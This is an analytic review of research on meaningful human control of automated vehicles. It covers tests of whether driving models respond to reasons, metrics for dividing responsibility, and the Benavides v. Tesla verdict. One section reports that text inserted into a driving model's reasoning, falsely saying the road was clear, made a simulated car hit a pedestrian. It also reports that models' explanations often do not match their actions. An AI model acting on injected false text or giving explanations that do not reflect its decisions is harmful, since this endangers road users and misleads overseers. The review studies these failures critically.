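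Such a score would still leave the software to decide when a rule no longer serves its purpose. For a situation as common as following a slow cyclist, legislators can decide this in advance by writing an exception into the rule. The car could then overtake lawfully, and the people who allowed it would be known.

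## Testing whether a learned driving model responds to reasons

Unlike a planner with explicit reason scores, a driving model trained end to end does not show whose reasons it responds to. It is a neural network that learns from recorded driving to turn camera images, and sometimes a written instruction, directly into a path for the car. Training adjusts all the network's numerical weights together, and no single weight represents the cyclist's comfort or the purpose of the centre line. The network may have learned to take both into account, but an engineer cannot look this up in the weights. To find out whether such a model meets the tracking condition, researchers have to change its inputs and observe whether the planned path changes, and how.

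### Responsiveness and conformity

A model conforms to human reasons if its decisions match what people want. It responds to them if its decisions would change in the right direction when the reasons changed. To test responsiveness, a researcher holds the scene fixed, adds or removes a reason, and compares the decisions. Many of these models answer partly at random, so the comparison is between probabilities:

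response = P(action | scene, reason) − P(action | scene, no reason).

The result should be positive for a reason that favours the action and negative for one that counts against it.

Suppose people want a car to overtake when a queue has formed behind it. Model A overtakes in 30 out of 30 runs, with or without a queue. Model B overtakes in 18 out of 30 runs with a queue and never without one. When there is a queue, model A does what people want 100% of the time and model B only 60%. But model A's response to the queue is 0, because the queue doesn't change how often it overtakes, while model B's is 0.6.

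*Cartender* (2026) points out that a model that ignores instructions and one that obeys them even when the scene rules them out fit recorded driving equally well.

### Thirteen reasons and a cyclist

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether models that take both images and text respond to reasons. They tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. These are general-purpose models, and in the test they only chose between overtaking and staying behind. Access and cost ruled out newer models such as GPT-5.2, so the results are for an older generation.

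The scene is again a car behind a slow cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. Each model received a simulated view from the driver's seat and a text with details such as the cyclist's speed (13 km/h), the distance to the cyclist (10 metres) and whether another vehicle was behind. The text also described the model as the decision-making component of an automated vehicle.

Additional text in the prompt gave the model the reasons, based on the 13 categories from the earlier expert interviews. This text put avoiding physical harm first and instructed the model to weigh the other reasons, including legality, against one another. The baseline prompt was the same without this text.

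In the first stage, Suryana and colleagues looked for a stable combination of model and prompt. The model either answered directly, reasoned step by step (chain of thought), or worked through the benefits and risks of both options (tree of thought). They ran each combination 30 times on an empty road, after the car had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds, and counted how often the model overtook, which they took to be the experts' recommendation.

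| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons, direct answer | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons, chain of thought | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Reasons, tree of thought | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

For GPT-4.1 with either method of reasoning, the response is 30/30 − 0/30 = 1, the largest possible.

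Suryana and colleagues then tried both methods in three scenes, once with no limit on the length of the explanation and once with a request for a few sentences. They selected tree of thought, which overtook as follows:

| Scene | Short explanation | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 97% | 77% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 0% | 93% |
| Vehicle behind, no oncoming car | 3% | 40% |

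They describe the 93% as strong agreement with expert judgement. But the experts had watched a video in which the other lane was empty, so they had not judged overtaking with a car approaching. Even for the empty road, the expert reference is weaker than this description suggests, because Suryana and colleagues mainly asked in their interviews what the car would do, and did not explicitly ask what it should do.

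Choosing the prompt whose answers agree most often with the experts also biases the test toward agreement, so the result is no evidence that the model would agree with experts elsewhere. Suryana and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation.

### Changing the circumstances

In the second stage, the reasons stayed in the prompt and the circumstances changed. Suryana and colleagues varied the time to collision with the oncoming car, the time spent behind the cyclist, whether a vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and the length of the explanation. This gave 120 combinations, each with 30 runs. They summarised the results in an equation for p, the probability of overtaking:

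ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015·T + 1.330·B − 0.872·U − 0.049·F − 4.184·L.

T rises from 0 to 1 as the time to collision rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and F does the same as the following time rises from 12 to 24 seconds. B is 1 if a vehicle is behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the explanation must be short. Each of these three is otherwise 0.

Suppose the oncoming car is 5.1 seconds from collision, so T is 0.5, and the automated car has followed the cyclist for 12 seconds. With no vehicle behind, no hurry and no limit on the explanation, the right side is −0.45 and p is 39%. A vehicle behind raises p to 71%. If the passenger is also in a hurry, p falls to 50%. If the explanation must also be brief, p falls to 1.5%.

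The model responds in the right direction to the most important fact, since it overtakes more often when it has more time. But it overtakes less often when the passenger is in a hurry, and a hurry is not a reason to stay behind. A model could reasonably ignore the hurry, since most experts ranked the passenger last. The following time had no statistically detectable effect, although it affects the cyclist's comfort and the driver's patience.

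The vehicle behind made overtaking more likely in this stage, when a car was approaching. On the empty road, it had cut overtaking from 77% to 40%, or from 97% to 3% with short explanations. It is hard to see why pressure from behind should favour overtaking only when overtaking is more dangerous.

Every run in this stage included the 13 reasons, so the results do not show whether the reasons made the model sensitive to the circumstances. Testing this would require a second set of runs without them.

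### A reason or its wording

The request for a short explanation has the largest effect in the equation. Its effect is larger than that of moving the oncoming car from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds away, although nobody's reasons for or against overtaking depend on the length of an explanation. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves the model less room to reason. That may partly explain the effect, but on the empty road the same request made the model overtake more often.

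The paper's abstract describes a test of whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but its discussion states that the test does not establish causal relationships. The test does show that the added text caused the change from 0 overtakes to 30, because the two prompts differed in nothing else. It does not show that the reasons in the text caused the change, because the text may have worked as permission. An instruction to weigh legality against other things implies that the model may break the rule, and a single sentence giving that permission might have led to as many overtakes as all 13 reasons did.

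Further runs could settle whether the model responds to reasons. Researchers could supply the reasons one at a time, which Suryana and colleagues did not do, or put obeying the law first, which should make a responsive model stay behind again. They should also reword the list of reasons without changing its meaning.

Rewording an instruction can greatly change how well a model drives, even when the meaning stays the same. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) replayed simulated routes with the same traffic and weather and changed only the wording of the navigation instructions. Paraphrases lowered the average driving score of LMDrive, a model that drives from written instructions, from 70.4 to 55.5 on a set of short routes. On the full set of routes, paraphrases raised the score from 35.6 to 40.8, and typing errors and odd capitals raised it to 45.1. A difference in results between two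 prompts is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured how much harmless rewording changes the score.

### Opposite instructions in the same scene

A passenger's instruction is a proximal reason, and it is easy to reverse. You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, gave driving models two opposite instructions in the same simulated scene, such as turning left and going straight on, when both were safe and legal. If s₁ and s₂ are 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

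- individual success = average of (s₁ + s₂)/2
- paired success = average of s₁·s₂.

A model that always turns left scores 50% on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Each model was tested on 192 pairs of instructions, drawn from 64 scenes with three wordings of each instruction. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 carried out 31 of the 384 instructions but completed both instructions in only two pairs. Across the six main models, 93.2% of the successes were on instructions whose counterpart in the pair failed, and no model completed a pair under all three wordings. In reconstructions of real streets, Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score but completed no pairs.

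A model that heads for the right parking space but stops slightly outside it also fails, so these results do not mean that the models ignored nearly every instruction. By a looser standard, Alpamayo 1.5 satisfied both instructions in 31% of the pairs in the first set of scenes. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) adds a control run with no instruction, which shows what the model would have done anyway.

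A car that tracks human reasons must also sometimes disobey its passenger. You et al. included requests that conflicted with safety or could not be carried out. The models failed all 24 trials in which the right response was a safe alternative to the request.

In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), general-purpose models similarly responded to the text of traffic rules without reliably recognising whether the rules were relevant. They answered 58–63% of questions about regional rules correctly when the prompt contained the right rule, but only 40–46% when it contained a rule that did not apply. The accuracy of a model that had learned the rules in training fell only from 67% to 63%.

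### Explanations that do not explain

Many driving models output written reasoning before they plan a path, but this text may not reflect the reasons they respond to. Suryana and colleagues checked 360 explanations, and all of them mentioned that crossing the lines was illegal. This shows that the model could state the rule, but not that the rule affected its choice.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often a model's explanation matched its change of speed, then replaced the explanation to see whether the planned path changed. Explanations from the driving model ORION matched its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. One replacement explanation made ORION plan a path 0.44 metres shorter than usual over three seconds. Shuffling that explanation's words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened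 the path by 0.85 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its explanations less consistently, but it responded to their meaning. Text about a pedestrian who was not there shortened its path, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it. This is closer to what tracking requires, but it makes false explanations dangerous. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text saying the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, but it always stopped without the insertion. The model had learned from real images, so simulated ones may have made it rely on text more than it would on a road.

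On real recordings, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of meaning = change in path after altering the meaning − change in path after a paraphrase.

The largest average effect, again for Alpamayo 1.5, was 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. When that model's unedited explanation described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a car that edges left on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. Another model, AutoVLA, produced explanations that matched the direction of its path in 187 of 202 scenes but did little to determine the path, since deleting an explanation changed it more than reversing the explanation's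 meaning did.

One remedy is to make the path depend on an explicit decision. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that the decision stated by an existing model, MindDrive, differed from its planned path in 94% of frames on one simulated route and 44% on another. In the proposed design, one part of the model issues a decision and another must carry it out. When a hand-written rule issued the decision instead, the path followed it in 7,372 of 7,375 steps. The design restores a place where an engineer can insert a reason, although the experiment did not test whether the rules were good.

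### From one cyclist to the road

All 3,600 answers in the second stage of the cyclist test concern one cyclist on one road. Repeating a prompt 30 times measures how much the model's answers vary but adds no new situations. The picture also stayed the same while the time gap to the oncoming car, given in the text, ranged from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. The model could therefore respond to the number alone, whereas a car on the road would have to judge the gap from images.

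Response time is another obstacle. With an oncoming car and no limit on the length of the explanation, the model took almost 20 seconds to answer the chosen prompt. A car 8.5 seconds away would probably have passed by then. For a demonstration in a driving simulator, Suryana and colleagues used short explanations, which took about five seconds. The simulated car overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when another car was coming.

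One proposal is to extend the test to merging, giving way and encounters with pedestrians. A regulator could run such tests without access to the software, but would have to repeat them whenever the carmaker retrained the model, because retraining can unintentionally change how the model responds to a reason.

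## Measuring who is responsible for an outcome

The tracing condition concerns who should answer for a car if it injures someone. Tests of a driving model cannot show this, although they can show whether the car responds to human reasons. Researchers have tried to formalise all or part of the condition with a scoring table, a framework for designers and governments, a count of the safe moves that one road user leaves another, and a ratio from information theory. These approaches do not all measure the same kind of responsibility.

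### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose a child runs into the road. An automated car brakes hard and misses the child, but the driver behind hits the car. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) open *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* with a case like this and ask who would be responsible, which depends on what "responsible" means.

Causal responsibility is how important someone's action was in bringing about an event. The child, the car and the driver behind all have some, because any of them could have prevented the collision by acting differently. Moral responsibility makes it fair to praise or blame someone. A four-year-old has none, but the driver behind may have a lot if she was reading her phone. Legal liability concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as a parent's duty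 to watch the child, a driver's duty to keep her distance, or an engineer's duty to consider the traffic behind when programming the brakes.

George and colleagues describe causal responsibility as a prerequisite for the other kinds. This is plausible for blame, as long as failing to act can count as a cause. It is less plausible for legal liability, since an employer may have to pay for a crash that an employee caused, and it is wrong for role responsibility, which exists before anything happens. Machines can also be causally responsible. If a measure assigns the automated car a large causal share of the collision, someone still has to work out which person, if any, should be held responsible for what the car did.

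### Four responsibility gaps

In 2021, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided responsibility gaps into four kinds. The examples in the table concern a driverless taxi that misreads temporary road markings and injures a cyclist.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Nobody could have foreseen the error |
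| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain the system's behaviour | The engineers cannot tell the cyclist why the taxi turned |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's decisions | The licensing authority cannot say why it considered the taxi safe |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their obligations, and able and motivated to meet them | Nobody at the company thinks that checking how the taxi handles roadworks is their job |

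A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Engineers might explain the taxi's error perfectly and still find that nobody was to blame for it. A law that makes the company pay would compensate the cyclist but would not explain the error. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and colleagues endorse Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's criticism of proposals that rely only on explainable software or on treating machines as legal persons.

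An active responsibility gap can exist long before anyone is hurt. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion among 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. Carmakers, dealers and driving schools can each leave this to someone else or to the manual.

### The evaluation cascade table

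The Delft group's evaluation cascade table, from 2019, scores the tracing condition directly. An assessor lists everyone who might answer for a vehicle and rates each of them on a six-point scale, with 5 as the highest score, for four aspects:

- A: exercise of operational control
- B: human involvement
- C: ability to understand and use the system
- D: ability to understand their own moral responsibility for it.

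The assessor takes the highest rating in each row, m, and works down the table:

- critical score for A = m_A
- critical score for B = the lower of m_B and the critical score for A
- critical score for C = the lower of m_C and the critical score for B
- critical score for D = the lower of m_D and the critical score for C.

The critical score for D is the final result. Once the score has dropped, nothing further down can raise it again.

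For a dual-mode car, which can drive itself or let a person drive, Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5. The score falls to 2 at row C because nobody understands well enough how the system works in practice. The 2 for row D may mean that awareness of responsibility was also poor, but even perfect awareness would have received a 2 after the low score in row C.

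The automated driving system receives the score of 5 for operational control, although the scoring rule mentions only human agents. Counting the machine in row A is sensible because, if only people counted, a driverless taxi would start at 0 and remain at 0, even though meaningful human control does not require anyone to steer.

The table uses only the highest and lowest scores, so it does not have to add ratings that only express an order. But it has a serious problem, because the highest ratings for understanding and awareness can come from different people. This could happen at the taxi company described earlier, where the engineer knows about a flaw and the manager accepts responsibility for sending the taxis out. The ratings below are invented.

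| Aspect | Engineer | Manager | Automated system | Highest | Critical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding of the system | 5 | 1 | – | 5 | 4 |
| D: awareness of responsibility | 1 | 5 | – | 5 | 4 |

The company gets 4 out of 5, although neither the engineer nor the manager meets the tracing condition alone. To fix this, the assessor should first take the lower of C and D for each person, and then the highest of those results. Both people get 1, so the company's score falls to 1 out of 5.

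In real crashes, too, one party can have the knowledge while another has the awareness. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) examined three crashes: a Tesla that drove into a lorry in 2016, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. They argue that the drivers could be expected to know that others might hold them responsible, but could not properly judge the systems or their own ability to react. The makers knew what their systems could not do, but many companies had used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. Calvert and colleagues conclude that neither drivers nor designers met the tracing condition. All three cases could still have scored well on the cascade table, with the makers' knowledge counted in row C and the drivers' awareness in row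 D.

The verdict on the makers rests on public statements, which are weak evidence of what individual engineers thought. In the Arizona crash, the Uber system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact, but emergency braking was disabled and the system was not designed to prompt the driver to brake. Anyone who approved that combination was well placed to see the danger. If that person also understood that others could hold them responsible, the crash traces to them regardless of the company's disclaimers.

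### Updating drivers, cars and rules

The cascade table describes a vehicle at one moment, but drivers gain experience and carmakers change the software. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) offers carmakers and governments a framework for following such changes. It has layers for people, vehicles and infrastructure, each ordered from distal to proximal. A legislator's aim of preventing injuries, for example, might become a limit on the operational design domain in the vehicle layer and a rule for road design in the infrastructure layer. A process diagram shows how experience in traffic leads to changes in the car, either directly through its designers or through public pressure and regulation.

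Designers should build in reasons that approximate human ones and add a safety buffer, b:

car's reasons → human reasons + b.

An engineer cannot calculate with this expression because its terms have no units. The buffer can still be concrete, such as two extra seconds for a takeover or a request for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre.

Calvert and colleagues concentrate on two kinds of change. In implicit proximal updating, the driver or the car learns from experience on the road. A driver who nearly hits the car in front may leave a longer gap the next day. In explicit distal updating, someone outside the car deliberately changes the car or its driver, for instance through a software update or a training course. They apply the distinction to three practical cases.

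The first case concerns distraction. From the end of 2020, people could play video games on the central screen of a moving Tesla. Tesla said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped the driver from playing. In late 2021, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within a week Tesla had made the games unavailable while the car was moving. Also in 2021, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet pages during driving. It reported the problem to the regulator itself and recalled the cars. Both companies made an explicit distal update, but Tesla acted only after pressure from the media and the regulator.

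Driver training is the second case. In a 2020 study by Shaw and colleagues, drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as drivers with special training to give driving their full attention when necessary. Mandatory training would be an explicit distal update. General Motors has applied for a patent on a car that would instead coach its driver on the road and adapt to the driver's skill. Calvert and colleagues class this as implicit proximal updating, although engineers would have designed the coaching deliberately.

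The last case is a car that learns by itself. Its training might reward accurate object detection or stable driving, which is not the same as serving human reasons. Calvert and colleagues cite cars that misidentified a crossing lorry or a tunnel, and recommend checking the whole chain from detection to steering against a basic set of human reasons.

The framework is useful for finding out who could change what, but it overstates the benefits of experience. Implicit updating can also make a driver complacent or a learning car harder for its designers to understand. Explicit updating, such as a software update or a change in the law, is much better for tracing because, unlike implicit updating, it leaves a record of someone's decision.

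Calvert, Johnsen and George give a plain-language version of the framework in *Automated Vehicles*. They suggest that governments, carmakers and other parties work through possible failures together and ask who would be morally responsible for each. They also suggest that carmakers and road authorities could be required to publish an action plan on meaningful human control, which investigators could consult after an accident. The plan would be good evidence of what people knew beforehand, provided it named individuals and not only departments.

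### Counting safe moves

None of these methods measures how much one road user contributed to another's danger. George and colleagues do this by counting moves. Their measure, feasible action-space reduction, compares the number of collision-free moves that road user j actually has with the number j would have if road user i had followed a norm:

FeAR(i, j) = Z[(n_norm − n_actual) / (n_norm + ε)].

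Z limits the result to between −1 and 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A result of 1 means i's move left j with no safe option. A positive result means i was "assertive" towards j, and a negative result means i was "courteous", leaving j more room than the norm requires. The norm, which George and colleagues call a *move de rigueur*, assigns everyone a default move so that nobody collides if they all follow it. They need a default because a road user cannot choose to do nothing, since even stopping affects the traffic behind.

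In their simplest example, two cars share a lane made up of a row of cells. The left car has two free cells behind it, one empty cell separates the cars, and the right car has at least four free cells on its far side. Each car can stay or move up to four cells either way. Suppose the norm is to stay. If both cars followed it, the left car would have four safe moves and the right car six.

Now both cars move one cell towards each other and collide in the gap. The left car's move cuts the right car's options from six to five, so its FeAR is (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17. The right car's move cuts the left car's options from four to three, so its FeAR is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. The right car gets the higher value for the same kind of move because the left car started with less room.

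The norm matters even more, as these values for the same collision show:

| Norm for both cars | Left car's FeAR | Right car's FeAR |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Move one cell right | 0 | 0.40 |
| Move two cells right | −0.25 | 0.50 |

On a street that is one-way to the right, the car on the left does what the norm requires, or drives more slowly, while the car on the right goes the wrong way. The car on the right then gets all the responsibility, which is reasonable. But much of this result comes from the traffic rule rather than from counting moves, so whoever chooses the norm for a disputed situation largely decides the result.

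A road user can have a high FeAR value even if there is no crash. In another example, a car at a junction is caught between a car approaching fast from behind and a car crossing ahead. The car behind gets 0.7 and the crossing car 0.6, whether the middle car hits the crossing car, is hit from behind or avoids both. George and colleagues therefore describe FeAR as responsibility for another road user's state and safety, not for an event. This is sensible because the outcome for the middle car partly depends on its own driver. But an investigator would need more than these values to divide the blame for a particular collision.

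The original formula can also miss responsibility that several road users share. Suppose two vans both block a cyclist's way out, leaving her two safe moves. If only one van had followed the norm, the other would still have blocked her and she would still have had two safe moves, so each van's FeAR is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If both had followed the norm, she would have had five, so together the vans removed 60% of her safe moves. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups. An earlier extension, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), replaces the grid with continuous movement and also uses the measure in advance to guide a vehicle's choice of action.

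George and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 version covers only a single instant and leaves out history and beliefs. If a driver cuts in sharply and then holds a steady speed, her FeAR may be zero a second later, although the car behind is still in danger because of her. The formula also treats all moves as equally likely, so an emergency swerve into a ditch could count as much as gentle braking. And it gives the same value to a drunk driver and to one who makes the same move during an unforeseeable heart attack, although only the drunk driver's move traces back to a culpable choice.

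### The human share of uncertainty

FeAR treats a car and its driver as one road user. To divide responsibility between a person and a machine that act together, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome Z has several possible values with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is

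H(Z) = −Σ p·log₂ p.

An outcome that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The human's share of responsibility is

R = H(Z | M) / H(Z),

where M stands for what the automation contributes and H(Z | M) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows M. If the automation settles the outcome completely, R is 0. If knowing M does not help to predict the outcome at all, R is 1.

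Suppose that an assistance system recommends braking in half of all encounters with objects ahead, and the driver decides whether to brake. She overrules the system in one encounter out of ten, equally often in both directions. The car therefore brakes half the time, and H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | M) = −0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits,

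so the driver's share is 47%.

| How often the driver overrules the system | Her share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 8% |
| 1 time in 10 | 47% |
| 1 time in 2 | 100% |

In the model, a driver can make the final decision every time and still contribute almost nothing to the outcome. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share of responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, so a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" can mislead.

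But a driver can score highly on this ratio by being unpredictable. A driver who tosses a coin to decide whether to brake overrules the system half the time and gets 100%. An attentive driver who examines every object and always agrees with a good system gets 0%, because her decisions can be fully predicted from the system's recommendations. A sleeping driver gets the same score, even though the attentive driver has carried out her role responsibly and would have intervened if the system had made a mistake.

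The shares are also averages over many encounters, so they cannot be used to determine who was responsible for a particular crash. The ratio does not measure whether the driver understood the system's limits or knew that others would hold her responsible.

### Driver and carmaker in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

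The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what it could do. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

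The cascade table gives one score for the whole arrangement of people and machine, so it could not have produced the jury's shares of responsibility. That score might have been high, because McGee could be expected to know that he was responsible for the car, and Tesla's engineers knew the system's limits. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

FeAR would compare the number of safe moves Benavides had with the number she would have had if the Tesla had stopped at the sign. If that number fell from six to one, the Tesla's FeAR towards her would be 0.83. The parked Chevrolet's would be zero if the norm allowed it to be there. The jury likewise put all the fault on McGee and the company, but FeAR assigns the 0.83 to the car as a whole and cannot divide it between them.

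The entropy ratio separates the driver's share of responsibility from the automation's, but the result depends heavily on how often drivers use the accelerator. Suppose the outcome is whether a car stops at such a junction. If inattentive drivers leave the decision to Autopilot, the human share is close to zero, and the ratio assigns them less responsibility the less they watch the road. If they often override the car's speed control with the accelerator, their share could be close to 100%. Neither figure is close to 67%, and neither measures fault. McGee's main failure was not watching the road, which was his duty whatever Autopilot was doing.

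Tesla's third of the fault also reflects decisions the company made long before the crash, such as where drivers could switch Autopilot on. FeAR covers only the moment of interaction, and the entropy ratio treats the design of the automation as fixed. The updating framework fits this part of the case better because Tesla could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads through a software update, which would have been an explicit distal update. The framework would not show whether failing to do so deserved 33% of the fault or 60%.

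The jury's figures can't establish whether the models are correct, because another jury might have chosen different shares and Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the company's total would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million, but its share of the fault would remain 33%.

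Even if the verdict stands, it does not establish that the tracing condition was met on Tesla's side. The jury could find the company at fault without deciding whether any one engineer or manager had both the knowledge and the awareness of responsibility that the condition requires.

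## What simulator studies, interviews and crashes show

People who blame a driver for a crash usually assume the driver could have prevented it. Formulas for human control depend on similar assumptions about how fast people react and how closely they watch the road. Researchers, mostly at Delft, have examined some of these assumptions using a driving simulator, interviews with Tesla users and crash analyses.

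### A motorcyclist the car does not see

George and colleagues used a driving simulator to study whether drivers experience meaningful human control and whether their steering reflects that experience. They compared haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor turn the wheel together, with traded control, in which they take turns steering. The 24 drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel.

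The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along 1.4 kilometres of winding country road, which took about 103 seconds. Drivers had no pedals. To overtake slower vehicles, the car repeatedly had to move into the opposite lane between oncoming vehicles. After one manual trial, each driver completed eight automated trials in random order, four with each form of control.

The automation followed a recorded path. Once in every automated trial, this path led into the side of a motorcyclist, as if the sensors had missed him. No warning sounded, and the car would hit him unless the driver steered away. The researchers had told drivers that the system might make such mistakes and that they had to intervene if it did.

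After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of the statements represent three of the four design properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from tracking and tracing.

| What the driver rated | Related property |
|---|---|
| Having sufficient control | Ability and authority |
| Being understood by the car | Compatible representations |
| Understanding the car | Compatible representations |
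| Working towards the same goal | Compatible representations |
| Feeling responsible | Link to a responsible person |
| Feeling safe | None |
| Trusting the car | None |

The study did not measure the remaining property, the moral operational design domain, because it was identical for both forms of control. The study also asked only one question per idea, which limits what it could measure. The question about feeling responsible, for example, covers only half of its property, because a driver cannot rate whether an investigator could trace a crash back to someone's decision.

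### Shared control against traded control

The researchers also measured how drivers steered. Their measure of disagreement, torque conflict, multiplies the driver's torque by the automation's and reverses the sign:

conflict = −T_driver · T_automation.

Conflict counts only when the driver and the motor push in opposite directions, each with more than 0.2 newton metres. If the driver applies 2 newton metres to the left and the motor applies 1.5 to the right, the conflict is 3. If both push left, it is 0.

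Four of the eight predicted differences between the two forms of control appeared.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster | 1.33 |
| Driver's peak torque | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
| Torque conflict, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the recorded path | No detectable difference | – |

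The two largest differences are hard to interpret because the study defined takeovers and reactions differently for each form of control. Under traded control, it counted a takeover when the driver's torque switched the automation off. Under shared control, it counted one each time the driver began to push against the motor, so a single long correction could count several times.

Reaction times have a similar problem. A driver under shared control can grip the wheel firmly throughout, so her arms resist as soon as the motor turns the wrong way. Under traded control, the automation steers only while her hands are nearly passive. Part of the faster reaction under shared control may therefore come from stiff arms rather than alertness. Time to collision avoids this problem because it depends only on how the car and the motorcyclist move, but the difference in time to collision is the smallest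 of the four and the least certain statistically (p = 0.03).

Drivers also rated shared control higher for control, safety, trust, understanding the car and working together with it. Several complained that traded control switched abruptly between them and the car and that readapting took effort. These comparisons were exploratory, and the results apply only to the two simple controllers in the study. Neither adapted its path to the driver, and the traded version gave no audible takeover request.

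### One link out of fifteen

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the trial. The data supported only one: the more torque conflict there was, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). A second link was statistically significant but opposite to the prediction, with slower reactions going with a stronger sense of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014).

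If none of the 15 links existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0033. The link between conflict and feeling understood is significant at that threshold, but the link between slow reactions and a sense of control is not.

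The 13 links that the study did not find may still exist, because it tested only 24 drivers and most of its measures cover the whole trial, although the failure lasted only a small part of it. A driver who saves a motorcyclist by opposing the motor with a conflict of 3 for two seconds, and otherwise lets it steer, averages about 0.06 over 103 seconds. A driver who steers against the motor throughout with a quarter of a newton metre, while it applies the same torque in the other direction, has about the same average but may hardly notice the disagreement.

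The study also tested for links that nobody had predicted. Seven ratings, nine measures of behaviour and three versions of the analysis (both forms of control together, then each alone) give 189 slopes, about nine of which would look significant by chance. The paper describes 13 unpredicted links. George and colleagues acknowledge that these are suggestions for later experiments.

### A stronger sense of control with slower reactions

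The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action. It tends to weaken as automation increases, and people who feel they did not cause something are less willing to accept responsibility for it. The sense of agency therefore matters to designers, but it would be a poor measure of safety if people felt it most strongly when they reacted late.

One explanation for the unexpected link is complacency: drivers who feel in control may relax and then respond slowly. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control had both the higher control ratings and the faster reactions. But that doesn't rule out complacency, because their statistical model accounts for the form of control, so the slope describes differences between trials with the same form. For example, drivers might rate two shared-control trials 7 and 8 and react in 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and rate two traded-control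 trials 4 and 5 and react in 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. Shared control would then have higher ratings and faster reactions overall, but within each form, the trial with the higher rating would have the slower reaction.

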